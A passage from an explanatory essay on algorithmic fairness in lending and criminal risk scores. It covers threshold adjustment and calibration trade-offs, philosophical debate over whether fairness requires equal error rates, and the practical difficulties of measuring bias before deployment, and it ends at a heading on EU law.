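When one threshold applied to everyone, Black borrowers who would not default were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian ones. Equal opportunity removed that gap and cost the lender about a quarter as much as demographic parity. Equalized odds cost more than equal opportunity because the lender could no longer benefit from its more accurate scores for white borrowers, and it made loans slightly harder to get for non-defaulters of every race. Hardt and colleagues recommend adjusting thresholds only when it is no longer possible to get better features or more data.

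### Keeping scores calibrated

Separate thresholds change decisions but not scores. A lender that wants the scores themselves to be both calibrated and balanced between groups has fewer options. Pleiss and colleagues explain why with a graph. The horizontal axis shows defaulters' average score, and the vertical axis shows how far repayers' average score falls short of 100%. For a group with base rate p, every calibrated set of scores lies on a straight line through the origin with slope (1 − p)/p. Groups with different base rates have different lines, which meet only at the origin, where prediction is perfect.

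The two groups can still have equal error among either repayers or defaulters. But calibration restricts each group's scores to a line along which error for repayers and error for defaulters rise together. The line ends at the uninformative score, which gives everyone the group's base rate. If one group's best score has more error on the chosen measure than the other group's uninformative score, no solution exists.

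The lending example nearly reaches that point. Under the best available score, group B's repayers average 61%, and no calibrated score can bring the average for group A's repayers below 60%. The lender therefore had to discard 93% of group A's scores to equalize the repayers. Equalizing the defaulters instead would mean discarding 93% of group B's scores, so which group loses information depends on which error the lender equalizes.

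Even if the lender accepts a five-point difference between the two groups' average scores for repayers, it still has to discard 57% of group A's scores. Pleiss and colleagues suggest that in practice it may be better to choose either calibration or equal error rates than to aim for a weakened form of both.

### Threshold adjustment in eight domains

Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, tested group-specific thresholds on a wider range of data than most studies use. Narla applied ThresholdOptimizer, from the open-source toolkit Fairlearn, to up to three models in each of eight evaluations, once to equalize selection rates and once to equalize error rates. The table shows the gaps for the gradient boosting models, in percentage points, before and after each adjustment.

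| Evaluation | Groups compared | Selection-rate gap | Error-rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Race | 85.7 → 57.1 | 100.0 → 65.9 |
| US income survey | Race | 30.2 → 37.3 | 76.7 → 41.7 |
| Law school | Race | 35.1 → 3.0 | 52.8 → 0.7 |
| Law school, same data prepared differently | Race | 34.2 → 1.4 | 51.8 → 1.6 |
| Consumer loans | Income | 2.4 → 1.8 | 5.3 → 4.9 |
| Agricultural loans | Business type | 0.9 → 3.1 | 7.3 → 17.7 |
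| Health survey | Race | 9.2 → 1.3 | 5.6 → 3.9 |
| Mathematics students | Sex | 23.7 → 21.5 | 31.4 → 11.4 |

Across all models, the adjustment for selection rates reduced the gap in 9 of the 14 cases that began with a gap above 20 points. It increased the gap in 3 of the 4 cases that began below 5 points. It reduced the gap in 2 of the 3 cases that began between 5 and 20 points, all of which came from the health survey.

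The five failures among the large gaps were mostly measurement errors. The COMPAS test data included only seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, and the gap between the highest and lowest groups depended on them. When Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 people, all six models for COMPAS and the income survey improved. The fifth failure involved a model that had nearly memorized its training data. The original procedure raised this model's gap from 23.5 to 36.3 points, but choosing its thresholds on other records cut the gap to 0.7.

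Adjustment did little harm to selection rates in the near-equal cases, since none of those gaps ended above 3.1 points. The error-rate gap for agricultural loans is more worrying, because the adjustment meant to close it more than doubled it. Narla sensibly suggests checking the size of the original gap before adjusting anything, but four near-equal cases from two datasets are too few to establish a cutoff.

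Accuracy losses varied widely. On the law school data, three models reduced the selection-rate gap by almost the same amount, but one lost 1 point of accuracy and another lost 16. The software also changed the models' goal to balancing accuracy on positive and negative cases, so some of each loss may be unrelated to fairness.

In the consumer loan data, a good fairness figure hid a drastic change in how many borrowers the model flagged as likely defaulters. Before the adjustment, it flagged borrowers in the lowest income quarter 2.8 times as often as those in the highest. Afterward the ratio was 0.97, close to parity. But the share of borrowers it flagged had risen from under 4% to about 40% in every income group, twice the actual default rate.

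## Does fairness require any of these equalities?

Equalizing rates means less accurate predictions, discarded scores and loans to people who will default. These losses are justified only if fairness requires equal rates. The theorems can't settle whether it does, because they prove only that certain averages and percentages cannot all match. Many writers' further conclusion that fair prediction is impossible depends on the moral claim that fairness requires these equalities, which several philosophers reject.

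### From the theorems to "fairness is impossible"

For risk scores, the argument runs as follows:

1. A score is fair only if it is calibrated within each group and also gives people with the same true outcome the same average score in every group.
2. The groups have different base rates.
3. The score does not predict perfectly.
4. When base rates differ, no imperfect score can meet both conditions.
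5. Therefore, the score is unfair.

The conclusion follows if the other claims are true. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that the two conditions conflict. Most real scores are imperfect, and most groups differ in their base rates, though biased records can exaggerate or hide the difference. The remaining claim, that fairness requires both conditions, is a moral one.

Some writers accept the whole argument. Two of the ProPublica reporters called calibrated algorithms such as COMPAS "simultaneously fair and unfair" in a follow-up article, which Long (2020) quotes in *Fairness in Machine Learning*. Kleinberg and colleagues were more cautious. They said that any set of scores is open to criticism, which allows that some of the criticism may be mistaken.

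A weaker version treats each equality as one part of fairness, so a score that lacks one is unfair in that respect. Long thinks this only postpones the difficulty, because if both equalities matter, decision makers face a moral dilemma whenever base rates differ, which is nearly always. They would also need to know how much each equality matters before they could trade one against the other.

### Hedden's coins

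In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) uses an imaginary case to test whether fairness requires any of these equalities. Each person receives a weighted coin at random, labeled with its true chance of landing heads, and then goes at random into one of two rooms. A predictor uses the labeled chance as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 50%.

Room A has 12 people with coins labeled 75% and 8 with coins labeled 12.5%. Room B has 10 people with coins labeled 60% and 10 with coins labeled 40%. If the coins land exactly in proportion to their labels, 10 of the 20 people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal.

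| Measure ("positive" means heads) | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 60% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| Negative predictive value | 87.5% | 60% |
| Average score of people who get heads | 69% | 52% |
| Average score of people who get tails | 31% | 48% |
| Share of all predictions that are wrong | 20% | 40% |

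This predictor fails ten of the eleven criteria Hedden considers from the literature and satisfies only calibration within groups. The theorems allow all the criteria to hold when base rates are equal, so they don't explain these failures.

Yet the predictor seems perfectly fair. It ignores the rooms and uses the best available information, and no other method could be expected to do better. If a fair predictor can fail a criterion, that criterion isn't necessary for fairness. Hedden adds that if the predictor is perfectly fair, failing the ten criteria doesn't make it even slightly unfair.

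The example only partly supports Northpointe's defense of COMPAS, because equal predictive values are among the criteria that fail. It supports comparing people who have the same score, but not comparing everyone labeled "higher risk".

One objection is that predictions about coins can't be unfair because they don't affect anyone. Hedden replies that prizes could depend on the predictions, and the predictions still wouldn't be unfair to the people in either room. He also extends the case to real behavior. Suppose a calibrated predictor estimates who will default on a loan, and the applicants are randomly split between two rooms. Depending on who ends up where, the predictor may fail the same ten criteria, but it isn't unfair to anyone because of their room.

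### Why one threshold gives different error rates

The rooms have different error rates because most of room A's coins are fairly clear cases, while all of room B's are close to 50%. Corbett-Davies and Goel brought this problem, called *infra-marginality*, into the study of algorithms from earlier work on police practices. On their view, a lender treats two groups alike if the least creditworthy person it approves in one group is as creditworthy as the least creditworthy person it approves in the other. But error rates are averages over everyone, including people far from the cutoff for approval.

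Suppose 200 more people from group B apply to the original lender, all so wealthy that they are certain to repay, and the lender approves them all. The group's true positive rate rises from 80% to 87% (520 of 600). The lender now violates equal opportunity, apparently in group B's favor, although it has not changed its treatment of any earlier applicant. It could bring the rate back to 80% by refusing 40 of the group B repayers it had originally approved, but it would be refusing them only because richer people from the same group had also applied.

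In an example from Long, the organizers of a caving trip need to exclude people over six feet tall but know only each person's stride length. They exclude everyone whose stride reaches a certain length, at which 80% of people of either sex are too tall. Men are taller on average, so the organizers wrongly exclude 40 of the 80 men who would have fit (50%) and 20 of the 100 women who would have fit (20%). To equalize these rates, they would have to exclude some women while admitting men with the same stride, who are just as likely to be too tall.

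Equal error rates are attractive partly because they resemble a fair lottery. If the organizers knew that 50 men and 100 women were short enough, but had to turn away 30 of them for lack of space, each person should have the same one-in-five chance of exclusion. Long argues that this intuition doesn't carry over to prediction, where the organizers don't know who is short enough and can only treat people alike according to the evidence they have.

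### Would anyone prefer to be in the other group?

Long's main argument concerns a teacher who grades two sections of a course. Section 1 has 20 papers that deserve an A and 10 that deserve a B. Section 2 has 10 that deserve an A and 20 that deserve a B. The teacher gives 10 Bs in section 1 and 20 in section 2, and in both sections 80% of the Bs are correct. So 2 of the 20 papers that deserve an A in section 1 (10%) wrongly get a B, compared with 4 of the 10 in section 2 (40%).

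Filbert, who deserved an A, got a B in section 2. He complains that he was four times as likely to get the wrong grade as he would have been in section 1. Long answers that Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in section 1, because the teacher would have graded his paper the same way there. If nobody in a group has a reason to prefer being in the other group, nobody in it has grounds to complain of being treated unfairly as a member of that group. Unequal false positive rates are therefore not unfair in themselves.

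The argument assumes that the grade depends only on the paper. If the teacher instead marked down borderline papers in section 2 because that section has more B papers, the grades could be just as well calibrated, but Filbert would have good reason to prefer section 1. The lenders in the profiling and wealth scenarios described earlier differ in the same way, even though their error rates are identical. If an applicant belonged to the other group and had the same finances, their score would change by two points in the profiling scenario but stay the same in the wealth scenario.

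Long's example shows that unequal error rates are not always unfair. Members of a real group with a high error rate may still have a valid complaint, depending on how the predictor arrives at their scores.

### Do the examples apply to race and sex?

A coin's label describes that coin alone. Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) point out in *People are not coins* that a risk score, by contrast, is based on other people. A court can't release a defendant a thousand times to see how often he reoffends, the way someone can toss a coin to find its bias, so it has to rely on what similar defendants did.

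Viganò and colleagues argue that people have a claim to be treated as individuals, so judging them by the behavior of others is wrong unless something outweighs that claim. Preventing serious crime might outweigh it, but perhaps only if the harm from mistakes is spread proportionately across groups. Equalized odds might then be a condition of fair predictions about people, even though it isn't one for predictions about coins.

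This reply shows only that the coin example leaves a possibility open. Viganò and colleagues do not claim to know which criterion, if any, would make the harm proportionate. Hedden's loan version also weakens the reply, because a lender would have to train that predictor on other borrowers' records.

The difference between rooms and social groups matters more. Hedden concedes that room membership involves no history of oppression and doesn't influence anyone's coin, whereas race and sex affect both how people behave and what is recorded about them. Random assignment would also rarely produce such a lopsided split between two large rooms. He answers that one counterexample is enough to show that a criterion isn't necessary for fairness in general.

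That is correct, but a defender of equal error rates can narrow the claim to groups that have suffered injustice. Lazar and Stone (2023), as quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argue that social facts can give people reasons to care about a model's performance, though those reasons don't apply "in every logically possible world". The coin example can't refute this narrower claim, because it involves no injustice between the people in the rooms.

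But even if group B has suffered discrimination, the arrival of the wealthy newcomers raises its true positive rate without changing how the lender treats anyone else. Equal error rates are therefore a poor test of equal treatment between real groups too, although a large gap may still be a good reason to look for mistreatment.

### Error ratios as a warning sign

Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, defends a role of this kind for errors. She first separates what a decision maker should believe from what they should do. A juror who is 75% sure that a man punched someone should acquit him in a criminal trial but find him liable in a civil one, because wrongly convicting him is much worse than wrongly making him pay damages. Similarly, a judge can use equal predictive values to decide how far to trust a score, but not to decide how to act on it.

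The balance between false positives and false negatives reflects how bad the decision maker considers each error. The English jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people go free than that one innocent person suffer. A court that applied this standard only to white defendants would be discriminating. Hellman therefore compares the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate in each group. For COMPAS, this ratio was about 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants, as one might expect if failing to identify a future reoffender were considered worse when the defendant was Black.

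Hellman accepts that this appearance can be misleading. If the police arrested the first 100 people they met on the street, the ratio would change even if courts required the same evidence for a conviction. In Hedden's example, the ratio is 3 in room A and 1 in room B, even though there is no unfairness. Hellman therefore treats unequal ratios as a sign of possible unfairness, not proof.

When a ratio is unequal, an investigator can check whether the records are wrong, for instance because the police arrest Black offenders more often than white ones, or whether they are accurate but reflect an earlier injustice. Suppose people who left school early reoffend more often, and many Black defendants left early because their schools were bad. A court that detains them on that basis uses one injustice as grounds for another harm, which Hellman calls "compounding injustice".

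The ratio adds little evidence for an auditor who already knows that the base rates differ, since unequal ratios are then likely anyway. It is useful for showing how the difference in base rates affects people, and therefore how much depends on whether the records are accurate. Hellman's preferred remedy is to make predictions more accurate, if necessary by letting the model consider race. For example, unstable housing might predict reoffending among white defendants but not among Black defendants, and a model that ignores race would count it against both groups. She argues that US law is less of an obstacle to using race in this way than many people assume.

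### Should a score mean the same thing in every group?

The coin example satisfies calibration, but one example can't show that fairness requires it. Long argues for calibration from the way miscalibrated scores affect people. Suppose that a score of 8 means an 80% chance of rearrest for white defendants but only 60% for Black defendants, and that judges, unaware of this, detain everyone who scores 8. A Black defendant with that score then has a 40% chance of being detained needlessly, twice the chance for a white defendant. The effect is the same as if the judges had accurate scores and openly set a lower threshold for detaining Black defendants.

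This is a good argument wherever people act on a score without knowing what it means for each group. It supports sufficiency more than full calibration. If a score of 8 meant 60% for everyone, judges would overestimate the risk, but by the same amount in each group. Hedden likewise suggests that fairness may require only that a score mean the same thing in each group, and that whether it matches the true percentage is a matter of accuracy.

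Hellman doubts that unequal reliability is unfair in itself. She imagines an exam that measures women's knowledge more reliably than men's. Whether this is unfair to men depends on whether the errors raise or lower their grades. If some poorly prepared men get high grades, well-prepared men and women alike can't distinguish themselves from those men. Her example doesn't undermine Long's argument, because in his case the errors all count against one group.

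According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hu (2025) argues that a score can't mean the same thing for every group a person belongs to unless it is perfectly accurate. Suppose a score gives each of 100 loan applicants a 70% chance of repaying, and 70 of them would repay. Of the 50 with steady jobs, 45 would repay, and of the other 50, only 25 would. The score is right for the 100 people together, but too low for those with steady jobs and too high for the rest. An auditor could keep dividing the applicants until each group contained one person, who either repays or doesn't, so only a score of 0% or 100% would be right.

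Defenders can reasonably reply that calibration matters only for socially important groups, such as those defined by race or sex. But this gives up some of the appeal of a purely statistical criterion, because someone has to decide which groups matter based on history and morality rather than the scores.

Calibration can also require a predictor to use group membership. In one of Hedden's examples, the coins have no labels, but everyone knows that the coins in room A land heads 10% of the time and those in room B 30%. The only calibrated scores are 10% for everyone in room A and 30% for everyone in room B. Hedden would rather give up the rule against using group membership than calibration. Someone who agrees with Viganò and colleagues that people should be treated as individuals may find that choice hard to accept when the groups are races.

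Eva (2022) defends base rate tracking, which requires gaps between groups' average scores to match the gaps in their base rates. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his reason is that rating two groups as equal risks is unfair when their actual risks differ. The encyclopedia gives airport screening as a counterexample. Airports scan everyone's bags, although some passengers are more likely than others to carry something forbidden, and people regard this as fair.

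The airport example is weak evidence against Eva's criterion because it concerns how the airport treats passengers, not how it estimates their risk. An airport could estimate risk accurately and still screen everybody. A more serious limitation is that a lender can satisfy the criterion by giving everyone in a group that group's base rate as a score, without distinguishing repayers from defaulters within the group, so the criterion is at best one requirement among several.

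### Care for each group and past injustice

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Babic and Johnson King (2025) argue that fairness requires a decision maker to care equally about each group. Like Hellman, they compare the ratio of false positives to false negatives across groups, and they treat a difference as initial evidence of unfairness.

Lazar and Stone place more weight on background injustice. They consider a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its makers could improve it without making predictions for the advantaged group unreasonably worse. The lender from the first section that knew little about group B made the right decision for 80% of group A but only 56% of group B. If group B is disadvantaged, and better data would help without harming group A, the lender is acting unfairly by this standard if it doesn't collect that data. This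 account explains why the same gap can be unfair in one case and harmless in another, but people will disagree about what counts as "unreasonably" worse.

Grant (2023) identifies a related problem, "evidentiary unfairness". Disadvantaged people often have fewer of the characteristics that predict success, so those who would repay a loan find it hard to prove that they differ from their neighbors. The creditworthy applicants whom the postcode lender refused had this problem. Their complaint is reasonable even if the lender applied one threshold to everyone and its scores were calibrated. The problem is a reason to look for better evidence about them, which equalizing error rates would not provide.

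### A conflict between statistics

Some critics reject the search for the right equality. Green and Hu (2018), quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argue that describing a clash between statistics as an impossibility of fairness is "mistaking the map for the territory". The theorems rule out certain combinations of numbers, but they do not establish whether a court or a bank can treat people justly.

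Hedden reaches a similar conclusion by distinguishing a predictor from the decisions and the society around it. He compares the predictor to a charge for driving into a city at rush hour. The charge takes a larger share of poor drivers' incomes, but the city could keep it and cut taxes for people on low incomes. In the same way, a court could keep a calibrated score and change how it uses the score, while the government addresses the inequality behind the scores. Hedden admits that such measures may be politically impossible, in which case there may be good reason to modify even a fair predictor.

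How a score is used can reverse the moral importance of its errors. Mayson (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out*, recommends that the criminal justice system respond to risk with support instead of restraint wherever possible. Long imagines using COMPAS to give money to people it rates at high risk of rearrest. A false positive would give money to someone who didn't need it. Equalizing false positive rates would mean raising the threshold for Black defendants, so fewer of them would get the money. Long concludes that in the original dispute, demanding equal error rates supported a plausible reform, detaining fewer Black defendants, but for the wrong reason.

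Narayanan (2025) argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that comparisons between groups have drawn attention away from more important questions. Even if ProPublica had found no racial gap in COMPAS's errors, people could still ask whether a state may jail someone for a crime he hasn't committed. Similarly, a hiring tool could treat every group equally and still be useless. Vendors advertise that their software has passed bias audits, but Narayanan knows of no vendor that has let independent researchers test whether its software predicts job performance. One video-interview tool gave a candidate a much higher score when someone digitally added a bookshelf to the background.

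Narayanan also argues that many injustices come from the lack of a way to challenge decisions. Dutch authorities used an automated system to accuse people of welfare fraud, and the scandal brought down the government in 2021. Narayanan would use fairness measures only as diagnostics that may reveal discrimination, not as constraints a system must satisfy. He concedes that it is hard to test whether small improvements to an algorithm delay deeper reforms.

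The theorems still apply when auditors use the measures as diagnostics. *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?*, a survey by a co-author of Kleinberg's theorem, points out that if an auditor runs all the standard tests, almost every algorithm will fail at least one. The auditor then has to decide which failures matter, which takes a view about what fairness requires.

Decision makers also can't wait for society to change. A bank that believes the labor market is unjust still has to decide on current applicants, and whatever threshold it chooses, it must balance lending to people who will default against refusing people who would repay. Passing difficult cases to a loan officer doesn't remove the conflict either. The survey describes classifiers that can satisfy all the criteria on the cases they decide if base rates are equal among those cases, but a person must decide the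 rest.

Sometimes the decision maker can end the practice altogether. Long thinks abolishing most pretrial detention is plausibly the fairest course. Critics of formal fairness are most persuasive in cases like this, where the practice itself is in doubt. They offer less help with lending, because a bank that stopped lending would harm everyone who would have repaid.

### What the original lender should do

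The original lender has no better information than before, and must choose a threshold. Suppose that a repaid loan does 1 unit of good and a default does 3 units of harm, counting the effects on both lender and borrower. If p is the chance of repayment, a loan does more good than harm when

p × 1 > (1 − p) × 3,

which means when p is above 75%. In group A, 85.7% of the applicants whom the lender has been approving would repay. In group B, only 72.7% would. The lender can continue as before, or it can calibrate its scores within each group and apply the 75% threshold to everyone.

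| Policy | Approved in A | Approved in B | True positive rates (A, B) | Good minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue as before | 560 | 440 | 80%, 80% | 200 |
| Calibrated scores, one threshold | 560 | 0 | 80%, 0% | 240 |

Someone who believes fairness requires equal error rates would choose the first policy and accept the loss of 40 units. Someone who thinks calibrated scores and a single threshold are enough would choose the second, although it refuses all 400 of group B's creditworthy applicants. The result is this extreme because the lender can sort each group into only two categories.

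Long would first ask whether the stakes are the same for both groups. If other banks avoid group B, a loan may do its members more good. If each repaid loan does 1.5 units of good, the threshold for group B falls to 3/4.5, or 67%, and the lender should approve the 440. But if group B's borrowers have no savings, a default may also hurt them more. If each default does 5 units of harm, the threshold rises to 5/6.5, or 77%, and the lender should refuse the 440.

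On Long's view, separate thresholds for each group can therefore be fair, but only if the reason is a difference in stakes rather than base rates. The lender would still have to justify them to individuals, because thresholds of 75% for group A and 67% for group B would mean refusing someone from group A with a 70% chance of repaying and approving someone from group B with the same chance. Long leaves open which effects should count toward the stakes. For instance, a court presumably shouldn't detain someone more readily because they are irritating and have fewer friends who would miss them.

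Hedden would want calibrated scores, but he allows that the lender might use different thresholds or the government might help group B in some other way. Eva would object to the lender's old practice of writing "80%" on every approval and "20%" on every refusal. Those scores average 54% in group A and 46% in group B, a gap of 7 points when the true gap is 20.

Hellman would see a warning sign in the second policy, under which all the errors in group B are refusals of people who would repay. She would have the lender check the repayment records and ask whether past discrimination explains the lower repayment rate. The first policy passes her test, since the two error rates are equal within each group. If Babic and Johnson King's ratio refers to numbers of people instead of rates, the first policy fails their test, because it results in 80 bad loans and 120 wrong refusals in group A, but 120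 bad loans and 80 wrong refusals in group B.

Lazar and Stone's account favors the first policy if group B is disadvantaged. Under the second policy, 80% of group A but only 60% of group B get the right decision. The first raises group B's figure to 80% without affecting group A. Narayanan's approach would add questions that neither policy addresses, such as whether refused applicants can appeal and whether the lender's income requirements exclude people who have trouble getting well-paid jobs.

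## Measuring bias before a system is deployed

The lender could compare its two policies because the example gave every applicant's group and true outcome. A developer testing a model before launch rarely has all of this information, and also has to guess who will apply and how the organization using the model will turn scores into decisions.

### What a tester has to work with

A developer usually starts with historical records, such as a bank's past loans, then trains the model on some of them and keeps the rest as a *held-out sample* for testing. A model can partly memorize its training records, so it may look more accurate on them than it will on new people. The tester runs the model on the held-out sample and compares its predictions with whatever the records contain about each person.

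| Measure | What the tester needs | What is often missing |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rates | Group and decision | The group, and the threshold that the user will choose |
| Error rates and predictive values | Group, decision and true outcome | The same, plus outcomes for people whom an earlier lender refused |
| Calibration within groups | Group, score and true outcome | The group, and outcomes for people refused earlier |
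| Flip test | A working model and a way to signal the group | Inputs like those in real use |
| Individual fairness | A measure of how similar people are | Agreement on that measure |
| Counterfactual fairness | Group and a causal model | Evidence that the causal model is right |

Recorded outcomes may also be wrong. The flip test needs neither outcomes nor data on people's actual groups, but it can't reveal a gap like the postcode lender's.

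### When nobody recorded the group

*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) describes how US credit card and car loan companies had to show that they didn't discriminate by race, but couldn't require applicants to state their race. They could only invite applicants to volunteer it for compliance checks. Health plans could ask new members, but not existing ones, about race and ethnicity.

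Even where the law allows organizations to ask about race or gender, they might not ask, and people might not answer. In the pymetrics hiring data, race was missing for 59.8% of applicants and gender for 52.0%. Employers decided whether pymetrics could collect this information. Bommasani and colleagues tested a position only if at least 30 applicants had reported their race, so they couldn't check most positions for adverse impact on Black applicants.

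Leaving out applicants who don't state their group can distort the result. Suppose the original lender asks applicants for their group, and everyone in group A answers. In group B, 60% of those it would approve give an answer, but only 40% of those it would refuse do, perhaps because people who expect a refusal are warier of the question. The tester then sees 264 approvals and 224 refusals in group B, a selection rate of 54% instead of the true 44%. The measured gap between the groups is 2 points instead of 12.

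### Inferring race from names and addresses

Regulators and companies sometimes estimate the missing information. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used a method called *Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding*, which combines census figures on surnames and neighborhoods. For each group, it calculates

P(group | surname, place) ∝ P(group) × P(surname | group) × P(place | group),

where ∝ means "in proportion to". Suppose two groups are equally large. A surname belongs to 4 in 1,000 members of group A and 1 in 1,000 members of group B, and a neighborhood is home to 1 in 1,000 members of A and 2 in 1,000 of B. The products are in the ratio 4 to 2, so someone with that surname in that neighborhood has a two-thirds chance of belonging to group A. The method assumes that, within each group, people's surnames are unrelated to where they live.

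This method supported a $98 million fine against a large car lender. Critics said it seemed to exaggerate racial gaps. Chen and colleagues tried to explain why, and their first example is a lender that approves everyone from a high-income neighborhood and nobody from a low-income one.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High-income neighborhood | 70 applicants, all approved | 30 applicants, all approved |
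| Low-income neighborhood | 30 applicants, none approved | 70 applicants, none approved |

The true selection rates are 70% and 30%, a gap of 40 points. A tester who knows only the addresses might assign each applicant to the more common group in their neighborhood. All the approved applicants then count as group A and all the refused ones as group B, so the measured gap is 100 points. The errors don't cancel out, because the lender approved every member of group B whom the tester misclassified.

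The exaggeration can occur even when a lender favors group B within each neighborhood. In another of their examples, the lender approves 70% of group A and 80% of group B in the high-income neighborhood, and 20% and 30% in the low-income one. Overall, it approves 55% of group A and 45% of group B, because more of group B lives in the low-income neighborhood. The tester who assigns groups by address gets 73% and 27%, a gap of 46 points instead of 10.

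Chen and colleagues propose counting each person partly in each group instead. An applicant with a 70% chance of belonging to group A counts as 0.7 of a person there and 0.3 of a person in group B. A group's estimated selection rate is then

(sum of the membership probabilities of approved people) / (sum of the membership probabilities of all applicants).

The weighted estimate gives the correct gap of 40 points in the first example. In the second it gives 18 points, which is still too high but much closer to the true gap than 46. With enough data, the estimate is exact if group makes no difference to the decision among people with the same surname and address, or whatever else the tester used to infer group. It understates the gap if members of group A do better than their neighbors from group B.

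They tested both methods on about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 that included applicants' self-reported race. When they estimated race from location alone, assigning each person to one group overstated the approval gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, while the weighted method understated them. When they raised the probability required to assign someone to a group from 50% to 90%, the share of applicants they couldn't classify rose from 6.5% to 63%, and the overstatement tended to grow.

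Both estimates were above the true gap in the example of the lender that favored group B, so a tester can't treat them as upper and lower limits. A developer can get a better estimate by inferring group from all the model's inputs as well as names and addresses. Those inputs account for any link between group and the model's decision, so the weighted estimate is exact if the membership probabilities are correct. To get correct probabilities, the developer needs some records in which people have stated their group.

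### How small samples hide or create gaps

Even with complete records, the sample may contain too few people from a group. If a tester observes a rate r among n people, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √[ r(1 − r)/n ].

n depends on the measure. Suppose a held-out sample contains 1,000 applicants, 100 of them in group B, and the original lender's rates apply.

| Measure for group B | Observed rate | People it is calculated from | Margin, in points |
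|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 44% | 100 applicants | ±10 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 60 defaulters | ±10 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 40 repayers | ±12 |
| Positive predictive value | 73% | 44 approved applicants | ±13 |

With 40 repayers, an observed true positive rate of 80% is therefore consistent with a real rate of about 68% to 92%. The gap between the two groups has a margin of error of 13 points, even with 540 repayers in group A, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from group B.

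To reduce that margin to 5 points, the tester would need about 490 repayers from each group. At group B's base rate of 40%, finding that many would take more than 1,200 applicants from group B, or over 12,000 in all if the sample keeps the same mix. The tester would still have only about a 50% chance of detecting a real gap of 5 points.

Combining characteristics makes the problem worse. If half of group B's 40 repayers are women, the margin for women in group B is 18 points. Dividing the sample again into three age bands leaves about seven repayers in each subgroup, too few for the formula to be reliable.

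Testers can't avoid this by looking only at larger groups. Ruggieri, Alvarez and colleagues (2023) point out in *Can We Trust Fair-AI?* that a model can be fair to Black people and to women without being fair to Black women. For example, suppose a lender approves 90% of creditworthy men in group A and women in group B, but only 70% of creditworthy women in group A and men in group B. If these four subgroups are the same size, the true positive rate is 80% for each sex and for each group, so comparing men with women, or group A with group B, doesn't reveal the disparity.

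Checking many small subgroups creates the opposite risk of false alarms. Suppose a model has a true positive rate of exactly 80% in 12 subgroups, and the sample contains 40 repayers from each. The highest and lowest observed rates will differ by about 20 points on average, just by chance. A tester who reports only the largest gap will make almost any model look biased.

The most direct remedy is to collect more records from small groups. A group's true positive rate doesn't depend on its share of the sample, so over-representing the group doesn't distort the rate as long as the tester picks its members at random. When extra records don't exist, the tester can at least report the number of people each rate is based on.

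### Why a developer's result may not hold for a buyer

A bias test measures how a system treats the people in the test sample, and a buyer's applicants may differ from them. Suppose a lending model approves 90% of repayers with a long credit history and 60% of those with a short one, whichever group they belong to. In the developer's records, two thirds of the repayers in each group have long histories, so the true positive rate is 80% for both. A bank that buys the model attracts many young people from group B, and only a third of its repayers in that group have long histories. Group B's true positive rate at this bank is 70%, although the model hasn't changed.

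Measures differ in how they respond to a new population. If a buyer operates where only 20% of group B would repay, and the model still approves 80% of the repayers and 20% of the defaulters, its error rates don't change. But its positive predictive value for group B falls from 73% to 50%, because more of the group's applicants are defaulters.

Pooling several populations can also hide differences between them. Ruggieri and colleagues trained a model on US census data to predict who earned more than $50,000, then adjusted its thresholds by race. Nationally, this brought each racial group's true positive rate close to the overall rate. They warn that a model corrected this way can still be unfair in particular contexts, which in their example are individual states. A regional bank would therefore need results for its own region.

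The buyer may also choose a different threshold from the one the developer tested. Suppose 80% of applicants who would repay score above 50 in each group, but 60% of them score above 70 in group A and 30% in group B. A developer that tests the model at a threshold of 50 finds equal opportunity. If a buyer with less money to lend sets the threshold at 70, applicants who would repay are twice as likely to get a loan in group A as in group B.

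Bommasani and colleagues report that some companies using pymetrics scores divided recommended applicants into "recommend" and "highly recommend", while others used five tiers. A company that interviewed only "highly recommended" people could have had a larger or smaller racial gap than the study measured.

Testing before launch didn't prevent disparities in that case. Pymetrics aims to remove bias from each model before clients use it. In a study that the company funded, outside researchers inspected seven models and found that pymetrics had constrained all of them during training to avoid adverse impact. Adverse impact still appeared for some positions, possibly because the applicants differed from the people whose gameplay data pymetrics had used for training.

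A model may also be only one step in a longer process, and combining fair steps can produce an unfair result. Suppose a bank lends only to people who pass two checks, and each check passes 80% of the applicants who would repay in both groups. In group A, the repayers who pass one check also pass the other, so 80% of repayers get a loan. In group B, passing one check doesn't change a repayer's chance of passing the other, so only 64% (80% of 80%) get a loan. Ruggieri and colleagues conclude that testers need to examine the whole system, including the people who act on its output. Before launch, a developer may not know who those people will be or how often they will overrule the model.

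### General-purpose models

A lending model has a known task, but a *general-purpose model*, such as the language model behind a chatbot, can rank job applicants, advise on loans or summarize medical notes, depending on its instructions. It has no fixed set of applicants, no fixed decision and no single true outcome. Its selection rate is therefore undefined until someone chooses a task, a group of people and a rule for turning the model's answers into decisions.

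The developer can invent tasks and run flip tests on them, but the results may not carry over to other prompts, as Karvonen and Marks found in hiring. Gaps between groups also depend on how the model's answers are used. If a model rates candidates from 1 to 10, the same ratings can produce different gaps in interview rates for an employer that interviews everyone rated at least 7 and one that interviews only those rated 9 or 10.

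A model's developer can run ground-truth tests if it has records with known outcomes, such as past loans. These tests measure how well the model does on those records with a particular prompt, and can't support a general claim that the model is unbiased. A company that builds a hiring or lending tool on top of the model is better placed to test for bias, because it chooses the prompt and the threshold. It may still lack data on applicants' race and later outcomes, and it needs enough access to the underlying model to run the tests.

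### What EU law requires

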